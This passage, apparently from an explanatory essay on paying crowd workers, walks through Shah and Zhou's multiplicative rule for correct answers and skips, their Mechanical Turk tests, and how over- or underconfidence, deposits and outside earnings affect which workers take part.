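| Ann (0.9) | 73 cents | 42 cents |
| Ben (0.7) | 34 cents | 42 cents |
| Cal (0.5) | 13 cents | 42 cents |

Ann answers, while Ben and Cal skip. The 42 cents serves as the stake, so nobody pays a fine. Shah and Zhou prove that the client has to pay it even to workers who contribute nothing. If skipping everything paid the minimum, an unsure worker would lose nothing by guessing and might win something.

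A simpler rule would pay 33 cents for each correct answer and 25 cents for each skip. It has the same threshold, but it pays 75 cents to a worker who skips everything and an average of 50 cents to one who guesses every answer. Under the multiplying rule, the worker who skips everything gets 42 cents and the one who guesses gets 13 cents on average.

Shah and Zhou show that the multiplying rule follows from a much milder requirement, that a worker whose attempted answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. Suppose the minimum is zero and a worker has answered one hidden question wrongly and skipped the others, so he gets zero. If his confidence on one of the skipped questions is exactly T, he must be indifferent between answering and skipping it, so his average pay if he answers must also be zero. Since no payment can be negative, he must get zero even if that answer is right. Repeating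 the argument shows that one wrong answer reduces pay to zero, however many others are right.

Shah and Zhou tested the multiplying rule on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers got a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the rule, and 35 used a version of it with several levels of confidence. Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower.

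Fewer errors per answer could simply reflect fewer answers, so Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The majority votes usually had a lower error rate in the version with skipping, often by half or more. However, the workers on ordinary pay had no skip button, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the payment rule from that of being allowed to say "I'm not sure". Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, and doubt that people who encountered the rule only briefly, for small sums, fully understood it.

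### What workers need to know and be able to pay

A worker has to judge his own ability correctly before his choice to take part can reveal it. Suppose Ben, whose accuracy is 0.7, believes that it is 0.9. Under the agreement scheme with a cutoff of 0.8 and $1 of effort, he expects to earn

2.08 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 1 = $0.33

on each comparison, so he takes part. In fact he averages

2.08 × 0.4 × 0.8 − 1 = −$0.33.

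Over 100 comparisons, Ben expects to gain $33 but loses $33. Mistakes like his also hurt the other participants. If half of the participants are like Ben and the rest average 0.9, Ann agrees with her peers less often and only breaks even. Participants less able than Ann lose money, even if they are above the cutoff. Underconfidence keeps able participants out, as with the AI bidders that could do most jobs but rarely won one.

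In 1999, Camerer and Lovallo tested how self-confidence affects market entry. People decided whether to enter a market in which profits depended on their rank, which was set by chance in some rounds and by skill in others. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, entrants together made an average profit of $16.87 a round when chance set the ranks and lost an average of $1.56 when skill did. Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that participants seem to have forgotten that the others had also chosen to take part because they thought they were skilled. Later researchers who included both men and women in every session couldn't reproduce the finding that overconfidence drove entry.

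The direction of the error may also depend on the task. Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard. Able workers may therefore stay away from a client's difficult job.

The client also has to be able to collect the fines. She can ask for a deposit, but for 100 comparisons at $2.08 each it would have to be $208, and Ann expects a profit of $33 on the work. An able worker who can't spare $208, or who dislikes the risk, stays out along with the less able ones.

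The cutoff also depends on what workers could earn elsewhere, which the calculation above assumed was nothing. If every worker could make 33 cents in the same time doing something else, the cutoff would rise from 0.8 to about 0.87. The client could lower it again by raising the reward and the fine, but only if she knows what the alternative pays. If abler workers have better alternatives, raising the payments may not be enough. For example, if Ann has an offer worth 50 cents and a worker at 0.82 has none, Ann passes and the less able worker takes the job.
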